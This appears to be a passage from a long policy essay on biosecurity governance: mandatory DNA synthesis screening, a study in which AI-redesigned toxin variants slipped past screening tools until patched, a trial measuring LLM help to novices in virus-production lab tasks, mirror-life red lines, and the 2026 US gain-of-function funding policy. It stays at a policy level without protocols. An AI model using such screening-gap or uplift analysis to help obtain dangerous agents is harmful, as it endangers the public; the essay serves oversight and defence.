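This is a fairly pure precursor rule because, unlike the federal research policy of July 2026, it applies whatever the scientist intends. But it is only a condition of funding, so it does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, and a future administration could revise it. NIST's work also depends on money that nobody has guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the funds.

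Only Congress can require screening across the whole American market. The bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would set comprehensive screening standards, but Congress had passed no such law by mid-November 2026. At that time, NTI counted two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and urged their sponsors to merge them. The House bill dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI hopes for a law early in the next one.

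The proposal has unusual backers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from June that calls for legislation. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Legislation would hold the DNA companies and their competitors to the same rules. The AI companies would also benefit, because DNA screening would make preventing misuse depend somewhat less on the safeguards in their own models.

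Europe was at an earlier stage when IFP reviewed the field in June 2026. Neither the European Union nor Britain had put a screening mandate into effect. The EU's Biotech Act, a largely deregulatory package, included screening as a security provision, and the British government had named mandatory screening a priority in 2025.

### What the checks catch

There is little public evidence on how well companies screen, partly because researchers withhold results that would show where the gaps are. IFP cites a 2025 study in which many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed the study's methods, but IFP replies that several unpublished audits, including one its authors worked on, also found screening inadequate across the industry. Outsiders can't examine those audits, but the finding that some companies claim to screen and do it badly is a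 good reason for NIST to run its own tests.

Another gap was in the screening software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern and checked whether screening tools still recognised them. They worked entirely on computers. According to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, the researchers produced more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins, and one tool flagged only about 23 percent of the variants. The researchers and the tools' developers then wrote patches, which raised average detection to 72 percent.

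*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports a higher figure of 97 percent. This is the patched tools' average detection rate for the variants that computer measures rated most likely to work like the original protein. Those variants matter most, but the figure can't be compared with the 23 percent, which describes a single tool and a wider set of designs.

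It is also unclear how many of the variants would have worked. IFP mentions laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. Horvitz's *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) later reported a harder test of the patched tools. Two of the four did well without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

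The episode is partly encouraging, because a small group of developers could repair the screening tools that suppliers already used, whereas nobody can recall AI design software that people have downloaded. But a patch doesn't help if a company doesn't screen orders, and IFP considers such companies a more urgent problem than redesigned proteins.

### How much coverage is enough

IFP argues that screening by some suppliers is useful even if others don't screen, because a buyer who can't tell which companies screen runs a risk with every order. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders at the companies that use it, and the buyer picks a supplier at random. If a share *c* of suppliers screen, the chance that an order gets through is *p* = 1 − 0.9*c*. Suppose also that each refusal has a 50 percent chance of ending the project,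 because police investigate or the buyer gives up, and that otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance of eventual success is then *p* ÷ (*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)).

| Suppliers that screen | Success on one order | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Going from 10 to 20 percent coverage lowers the buyer's chance of eventually succeeding by only 5 percentage points, while going from 80 to 100 percent lowers it by about 26. IFP's more detailed model, which also includes deterrence before the first order, shows a similar pattern, with almost no benefit from patchy screening and a rapid rise once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. IFP's goal is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, which it thinks voluntary adoption won't achieve.

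The results in the table depend on refusals having consequences and on the buyer not knowing which companies don't screen. If refusals had no consequences, a persistent buyer would eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table, so the duty to report suspicious orders matters about as much as the refusal. If the buyer could identify a company that doesn't screen, coverage elsewhere would hardly matter. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the new American policy will create such a list because funded scientists need to know where they may buy. A law that covered every supplier would ease this conflict, at least inside the United States.

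### Hands-on skill and the novice trial

Buying DNA is probably not the rate-limiting step. Legitimate customers order it online, and IFP estimates that the material for a small viral genome, which cost $300,000 in 2002, now costs less than $1,000. According to the expert ratings in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, the main difficulty is in the laboratory. Specialists disagree about how much of that difficulty is skill that people learn by practice and how much is knowledge that an AI model could supply.

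Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

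Four people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trial had only nine successes in all and could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other measures favoured the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled estimate, made after the fact, puts the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

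People who think that hands-on skill is the bottleneck can point to how the participants learned, and to how much more AI helped novices with biology problems solved at a computer than with lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a careful technique than to follow a description of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which tested computer-based problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

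But the laboratory trial doesn't cleanly separate skill from knowledge. Growing cells was expected to be hard for beginners because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group managed it. Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, and the models often gave them wrong information about it. A better model could correct those errors without improving anyone's manual skill.

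Making a virus in real life would also be harder than completing the study's tasks, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. The completion rates are therefore not estimates of how often a novice could make a virus.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old and far behind the best current ones. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for a worst-case estimate, and writers at IFP, which helped fund the trial, would bet that it is the last null result of its kind. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quotes the June open letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode".

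If AI makes production easier, screening becomes more valuable, even though it doesn't act on the hardest step. In the illustrative three-step project, halving the chance of obtaining supplies removed five times as much risk after that change as before it. But the remaining risk would still be higher than it was before the change, and a partial check protects less when more people try.

### Other routes, desktop machines and borders

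Visibility is the condition for a good precursor rule that screening meets best. The supplier sees the order before shipping it, so it can stop the sale instead of investigating afterwards.

Synthetic DNA is close to necessary, but there are other routes. IFP calls live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint, because someone who already has one doesn't need to build it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, another expert in Wang's report, objects that the policy focuses on synthesis although there are many other ways to modify DNA. Her objection is a reason to guard those methods too. It would count against screening only if they were as easy as ordering DNA, and IFP's comparison of control points suggests they are not for most engineered pathogens.

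Desktop synthesisers could do more to weaken the control, since they let a laboratory print DNA without placing an order. The new American policy requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. But this requirement covers only new machines. The policy encourages owners to trade in older ones without requiring it, and Gronvall worries about the many already in use. IFP thinks the number in use is still small and sees a chance to act before it grows, because building in a safeguard now is far easier than refitting thousands of machines later. By its count, though, nobody works full time on securing them.

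National rules leave another gap, because an American policy doesn't bind a foreign company that sells elsewhere. The usual reply is that mandates in the United States, China and the European Union would cover most of the industry, because together they have about 70 percent of gene-length suppliers. American purchasing power may also help. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. But American purchasing power gives no leverage over companies that don't want American customers, and it can't replace a mandate in China, which has more suppliers than any other country.

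Buying synthetic DNA does not meet the condition that a restricted step should have few beneficial uses, because nearly everyone who buys it is doing legitimate work. The policy is still defensible because it restricts particular orders and leaves the material on sale, so the effects on legitimate buyers are mostly delays, false alarms and fees. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $70 to $210 for a typical gene-length order. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also expects the policy to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers.

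A British cost-benefit analysis cited by IFP estimates that society gains £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. That ratio depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood, and nobody can measure either well. IFP presents screening mainly as a way to gain time until vaccines, protective equipment and other defences are ready. Gronvall would put more money into those defences now, since vaccines and prepared hospitals would also help against a natural pandemic, which screening can't prevent.

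## Mirror life and the choice of which step to forbid

DNA screening defends against weapons that a skilled group could already try to build. With mirror life, the question of what to forbid comes up much earlier, because nobody can make a mirror organism yet. Most scientists who have studied the idea think nobody should make one, but biologists, ethicists and security researchers have argued in public since late 2024 about which earlier steps to forbid.

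Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property *chirality*. It matters because the molecules of living things work by fitting together, and reversing one can stop it from fitting the others. With few exceptions, known life uses only one version of each kind of molecule. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA are right-handed. In a mirror organism, all of these would be reversed. Such an organism could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and these molecules would all have to reverse at once.

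Chemists have already made mirror proteins and lengths of mirror DNA. Some laboratories are developing drugs from them, because the body is slow to break down molecules that its enzymes don't fit. These drugs can't reproduce the way a mirror bacterium could.

### The warning of December 2024

Some biologists once thought this mismatch with ordinary life would make mirror organisms safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis presented mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who warned against creating mirror life.

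*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) gives two main reasons for concern. Immune systems detect and destroy microbes largely through molecules that have to fit together, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies, and the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They call their analysis uncertain, but they think nobody should create such an organism without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

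Containment doesn't change their view, because laboratory accidents happen, a bacterium could evolve past a built-in safeguard, and somebody could remove the safeguard on purpose. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. The most likely practical use of a mirror bacterium would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways.

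Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the capability was probably at least ten years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a range of ten to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also expect it to take at least ten years, but say that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten that time. According to Think Global Health, scientists cannot yet make mirror versions of all the necessary components, and nobody has made even an ordinary living bacterium from entirely non-living parts. These dates are expert judgements about work that nobody has done.

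### The gap in the warning

The fullest response came from a discussion group that had been meeting for about five years. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), two synthetic biologists, a philosopher of science, a social ethicist and a bioethicist agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Both biologists had signed the warning, but the group thinks the warning was incomplete because it barely addressed which precursor research should remain acceptable.

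Readers could therefore take the warning to permit all precursor research until the last step to a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, or to forbid any research that could someday help to build one. Such a ban would stifle much of biology, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

This criticism is fair but slightly overstated. In a manuscript version of the *Science* article, Adamala and colleagues do name two precursors whose production they want to prevent: a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient for building a cell. They also suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, much as suppliers screen orders for ordinary DNA. They want no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for research or medicine, and they think much work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. They don't settle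 whether to restrict research that goes beyond basic chemistry but stops short of these two nearly complete sets of parts.

### What makes a line hold

Evans and colleagues picture the research as a slippery slope, with basic biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They propose barriers along the slope, with work allowed above a barrier and forbidden below it. When research reached a barrier, scientists and the public would stop to decide whether to keep it or choose another further down. A 2016 report from the American National Academies took a similar approach to *gene drives*, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. It proposed moving from contained trials of modified mosquitoes to field trials and then to monitoring after release, with the option to stop at each stage.

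A good barrier has to be clear enough that everyone can tell which side a project is on. A rule that allowed gene editing only for "serious" diseases would fail this test. Sickle cell disease is plainly serious, but people disagree about deafness and extreme shortness, and each approved case makes the next easier to approve.

A barrier also needs moral weight, meaning a reason to stop there and not slightly further on. For instance, a regulator could limit research that mixes human and animal cells in embryos to animals below a certain level of intelligence. But even if researchers could measure intelligence exactly, it would be hard to justify allowing rats and forbidding pigs.

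Evans and colleagues use the line between somatic and germline gene editing as their model. Somatic editing changes cells in an existing person, while germline editing makes changes that descendants inherit. The difference is easy to understand, and most European countries have written it into law. The line has held for about 50 years while doctors developed somatic treatments, including one for sickle cell disease. When more precise editing tools arrived, people expected scientists to stop and think before using them on embryos.

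The line against implanting gene-edited embryos has held, but not perfectly. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted such embryos in women, and a court later sent him to prison. The line made his violation obvious and the condemnation widespread, but it didn't stop him. The immediate harm fell on a few people, whereas a single violation of a ban on creating mirror organisms could be irreversible.

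Bad definitions can also make a restriction too broad. The law professor Alta Charo gave two examples at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Early bans on human cloning often covered pure laboratory work as well as the creation of cloned babies, which was the real concern. Some early bans on fetal tissue research also covered embryos, because they defined a fetus as anything from the fertilised egg onward. Charo also warned against moratoriums that don't specify what would end them, which in her view are really prohibitions.

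### Five places to stop

Evans and colleagues offer five candidate barriers for discussion, ordered from the earliest step toward mirror life to the last.

One option is to forbid building an ordinary ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, from scratch. Nobody can do this yet, and people trying to make a mirror ribosome would almost certainly work out the ordinary version first, so a ban here would protect against every later step. The line is also fairly clear. But of the possible bans, this one would sacrifice the most. An ordinary ribosome is harmless, and scientists would give up a fuller understanding of how cells make proteins, and perhaps better protein drugs, in a field that mostly has nothing to do with mirror life.

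A mirror cell could not live without a mirror ribosome. Evans and colleagues argue that if nobody built one, work on every other mirror component could go ahead without leading to an organism. A violation would also be obvious. The main loss would be in medicine, because a mirror ribosome might produce drugs that last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions. The group suggests that building a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, since the next barrier is much closer to a living cell.

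A ban on enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane would still let researchers use a mirror ribosome outside a cell, which would preserve most of the medical benefit. The ban is easy to define because a cell must have an enclosure. But by the time research reached this step, scientists and companies would have money and careers invested in the work, and the remaining steps might be hard to stop.

A ban on reproduction in the laboratory would let researchers build a mirror cell as long as it could not copy itself. The danger comes from uncontrolled growth, not from one isolated cell, and the public readily understands why self-copying things are risky. But Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone would do the work needed to reach this point if they then had to stop. The ban would preserve little research that people want to do, and it would leave the dangerous step very close.

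**No reproduction outside the laboratory.** The last barrier would permit living mirror bacteria that could survive only in tightly controlled conditions. It restricts the least research and offers the least protection. It is also the hardest to verify, because nobody could safely test how the bacteria would behave outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues had already rejected it because engineers could remove the safeguards fairly easily once the organism existed.

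The two tests favour different barriers here. The barriers with the most obvious moral weight concern self-reproduction, but they come too late to be safe. The mirror ribosome comes earlier and is a clear line to a biologist, but few other people would feel that making one was wrong. Charo observed that fears of harmful consequences have driven the debate on mirror life, whereas bans on cloning and germline editing also drew on moral outrage. A ribosome rule could not rely on such outrage, so it would need more support from law and research funders.

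How much protection a ban on mirror ribosomes would give also depends on how hard it is to get from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism. At the workshop, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could open a route to self-replication. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought that large technical hurdles might still separate a mirror ribosome from a mirror organism. If Ellington is right, allowing mirror ribosomes would come close to allowing mirror organisms. But if Schneider is right, forbidding a later step instead might be safe enough and would preserve the medical uses.

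Forbidding a single step also makes all the protection depend on enforcing one rule. If only the mirror ribosome were forbidden, laboratories could freely produce every other mirror component. The consultants who planned the control of atomic energy in 1946 wanted several controls for a similar reason. Forbidding the mirror genome and protein set as well, as Adamala and colleagues would, could add protection while restricting little other work, since a complete set of parts seems to have few uses apart from building an organism.

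### The firebreak

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) includes a reply from an adjunct senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scientist accepts that stopping points are a good way for legitimate researchers to decide what to allow, but thinks Evans and colleagues pay too little attention to people who would create and release mirror organisms to cause a catastrophe.

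Some people will break any set of rules. With other dangerous technologies, vaccines, hospitals and emergency services can limit the damage, but the RAND scientist doubts that they could do so with mirror life. However, people who want to cause a catastrophe can't carry out the long and expensive foundational research themselves. They depend on legitimate laboratories to do it and publish the results, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". The RAND scientist wants a *firebreak*, a gap between permitted research and a mirror organism that is too wide for a malicious group to cross. According to the letter, this might rule out useful science, but that may be necessary to avoid a far worse outcome.

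Evans and colleagues ask whether an honest scientist would know when to stop, but under the firebreak argument, a barrier's effectiveness depends on how much work would remain for a dishonest one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the whole path to a mirror organism costs $1 billion and that a hostile group can spend $50 million. If permitted research completes 60 percent of the work, measured by cost, the group cannot afford the remaining $400 million. If permitted research completes 95 percent, the group can afford the remaining $50 million.

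The gap also narrows with time. If better tools halved the cost of the remaining work every two years, $400 million would fall to $50 million in six years without anyone breaking a rule. A firebreak therefore has to start well before the point that looks safe today, or move to earlier steps as costs fall. Adamala and colleagues similarly asked for rules that would leave anyone attempting a mirror bacterium with several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and for regular reviews as science opened new routes.

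The argument is strongest when the threat comes from small groups. A government with a billion dollars could do the foundational research itself, even in secret. A firebreak would still delay it, but only agreements between countries, or a shared belief that the organism would harm its maker too, could remove the reason to try.

A second letter in the same exchange comes from a University of Minnesota geneticist who once worked toward mirror cells and now opposes creating them. The geneticist was working on one part of a large problem and lacked the training to consider how the work might affect ecosystems or medicine. Nothing in the project would have brought in someone with that training, and the geneticist says the field was lucky to notice the danger in time. This supports the stopping points that Evans and colleagues propose, even if those points are not enough against malicious actors.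 A wide firebreak can prevent deliberate misuse, but only if someone first notices that a promising project is heading toward catastrophe.

### The case for continuing

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the best-known case against early restrictions. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), a comment in *Nature*, Zhu agrees that prohibiting dangerous molecules or organisms should be uncontroversial and that early public discussion can be useful, but objects to halting research over distant, poorly understood risks. Zhu's laboratory took almost four years to make a fragment of mirror protein about 470 amino acids long. It has worked on a mirror ribosome for almost ten years and expects to need several more.

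MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) reports that Zhu considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. Zhu and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research that could have medical benefits. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, similarly thinks that the risks deserve attention but that "we should not restrict research too early", as quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

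Zhu and the people who issued the warning both oppose dangerous organisms and want research on mirror drugs to continue. They could still disagree about the mirror ribosome, which is one of Zhu's research goals and the step that Evans and colleagues suggest forbidding for now. Cuéllar and colleagues caution that some scientists may have a vested interest in protecting their own lines of research. That is a reason to consult other people too, but it doesn't refute Zhu, whose estimate of the difficulty comes from years of doing the work.

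The difficulty of creating mirror organisms can support either restricting earlier steps now or waiting. If mirror organisms are decades away, a ban on creating them would disrupt almost no work now, and restricting earlier steps seems less urgent. But a rule is easier to agree on before people depend on the work it forbids. A scientist involved in the warning told SciTechDaily that there was a chance to define the lines "before anyone's livelihood depends on this". That chance is already smaller for the mirror ribosome than for a mirror cell.

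Some scientists doubt the danger itself. Ellington, who later called the mirror ribosome a possible red line, told Scientific American in 2024 that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Ellington compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger and should have included more on how the immune system might respond, what makes bacteria harmful, and the many drugs that could help (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025).

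Evidence on these points is thin. According to the National Academies, it is unclear how well immune cells could engulf and digest a mirror bacterium. At least one study suggests that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror proteins, but nobody has tested this. Researchers can study how immune systems react to separate mirror molecules without moving closer to creating a mirror organism. Other questions may be impossible to test safely. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the record of a January 2025 British government meeting where participants concluded that people won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life is created.

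This uncertainty matters more for a ban on mirror ribosomes than for a ban on mirror organisms. Even a small chance of irreversible, worldwide harm is a strong reason not to create an organism that has few uses. A mirror ribosome might bring real medical benefits and is not dangerous by itself, so the case for forbidding it depends much more on how likely that harm is. A sceptic can therefore accept a ban on mirror organisms and still reject one on mirror ribosomes.

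### Prevention before the capability exists

Cuéllar and colleagues use the history of nuclear weapons to argue that preventing a capability is better than controlling its spread. By the time governments took up the issue of atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already used the bomb, and later treaties limited proliferation but did not stop it. By contrast, nobody has made mirror bacteria. They also appear to offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage that many were unwilling to give up.

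The argument is strong for the organism itself, because a promise not to build something that doesn't exist requires no one to disarm and no inspectors to find hidden stockpiles. It is weaker for the steps leading to the organism. Cuéllar and colleagues consider the downsides of action small and think it possible to prevent mirror bacteria without unduly hindering work on mirror molecules. But they also say that the red lines "are not yet clear", so nobody can yet know how large the downsides would be.

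Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report from July, give a further reason to act early. The first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They doubt that *adaptive governance*, in which rules change as a technology develops, would offer much protection, because they expect few reliable warning signs. This challenges Evans and colleagues, whose barriers rely on people noticing a milestone and then deciding what to do. A mirror ribosome would be a very visible sign if published but not if made in secret, so the value of a stopping point depends partly on how openly the field works. The report therefore recommends transparency and early cooperation with scientific powers, especially China. It also recommends that the United States commit not to develop mirror life, even if it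 suspects that others are doing so.

Kalra and colleagues are also less confident than Cuéllar and colleagues that nobody will want a mirror organism. They say scientists might want one because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk, or expect mirror life to work as a controllable weapon. The last belief may well be mistaken, but a government that held it could still start a programme, and rivals might then feel pressure to follow.

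### Where institutions stand

Support for preventing the creation of mirror bacteria has grown faster than agreement on precursors. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria, and they urged public and private funders to commit not to fund such work. The US federal policy of July 2026 withholds research funding for creating them. Cuéllar and colleagues note that funders' commitments work only if as many funders as possible join, especially the largest, because a researcher refused by one could otherwise turn to another.

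UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further in a July 2025 draft report and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Charo pointed out that no mechanism exists to enforce it. In 2025, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the main findings of the *Science* article and also saw value in further research on mirror molecules as medicines.

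The National Academies workshop did not try to reach a consensus. It was requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of eleven people who co-wrote the warning, but sceptics also gave their views. James Smith of the Fund asked for clear technical milestones that would serve as stopping points. Romy Chakraborty, who helped to plan the workshop, thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. Several participants stressed the benefits of mirror molecules and the need for better evidence about how mirror organisms would fare in nature.

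RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published on 17 November 2026, is meant for officials who might come across mirror life in briefings, research proposals or international discussions. It explains the science, the possible risks and benefits, and how someone might create mirror life, so that later policy discussions can start from the same facts. It estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

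## Rules aimed at the dangerous result itself

The July 2026 American policy bars federal funding for creating a mirror organism but does not specify which of the earlier steps debated by Evans and colleagues to restrict. It treats dangerous pathogens similarly. Scientists may use many methods and organisms, as long as the work doesn't lead to a forbidden result.

The list-based rules it replaced were easier to follow, but a list covers harmless work on a listed organism and misses dangerous experiments on an unlisted one. Mirror bacteria could hardly appear on a list of known pathogens. Tucholski (2026) sees a similar difficulty with synthetic cells, which range from simple assemblies that can't replicate to entities with their own genomes. Synthetic cells fit badly into rules based on DNA sequences or types of organism, so Tucholski wants oversight to depend on a system's properties, its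 intended use and the setting where people will use it.

The U.S. Government policy bans federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which gives a biological agent new properties that make it more dangerous. The seven forbidden outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effect
- giving the agent resistance to treatment or helping it escape detection
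- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing the hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This condition should keep routine laboratory work out of the ban, but its definition is broad. It covers an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, trade losses in an important farm commodity, and combined effects on areas such as health care, tourism and fishing.

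### How far back the ban reaches

The ban applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes. The word "seeks" lets officials refuse a project because of its aim, even if it would probably fail. "Substantial risk" extends the ban to scientists who don't want the outcome but whose experiment might well produce it.

Projects that could "potentially" lead to a forbidden outcome need a special review before they can receive money. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't define "substantial risk", the threshold for banning a project, and it gives no number for either threshold, so the line between a reviewable project and a banned one is imprecise.

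The lead scientist must first state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan for changing the experiment so that it will not produce a forbidden outcome. A single federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. Previously, the agencies did these reviews themselves. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework.

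If approved work turns out to fit the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such an unexpected result can lose current funding and be ineligible for future funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern.

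The policy covers far less of the earlier work for mirror life. Its footnote mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, not a mirror ribosome, genome or any other precursor. A ribosome project would need special review only if experts saw a non-trivial chance that the project itself would produce a dangerous agent, and today they probably would not. Federal money could therefore pay for many of the steps toward a mirror organism through individually harmless projects, which is what the RAND scientist who argued for a firebreak wanted to prevent.

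The exemption for designing biological agents on a computer ends once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. It also doesn't cover work involving a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI instead of banning funding for it. The exemption is reasonable while making the agent remains difficult, but if that became easy, the policy would apply too late to control the design.

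### Tuberculosis and the cost of a vague outcome

In its summary of the policy, the government promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective policies. The Department of Health and Human Services added in a July press release that the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and quoted Bhattacharya as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research brings enormous benefits.

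Some of the critics want strict controls too. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long called for tighter rules on risky pathogen research, but he says the ways to implement this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, says the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and warns that broad definitions and high penalties will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, who also criticised the narrow focus of DNA screening, told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases.

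Gronvall's more basic objection is that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. They know what they plan to buy or handle, so they can apply a rule about materials, but to apply a rule about outcomes they have to forecast the result.

The harm this can do was already visible in 2025, after a May executive order told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, using wording that the 2026 policy largely repeats. NIH suspended about 40 projects, around half of them on tuberculosis. Huxiu notes that scientists don't usually regard the tuberculosis bacterium as a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly.

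Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the part of the order about making an agent resistant to treatment. Yet most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it. Research on resistance can look like research that creates resistance, especially to an official working from a one-sentence definition. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a delay in finding new drugs does real harm, although nobody can say what these studies would have found.

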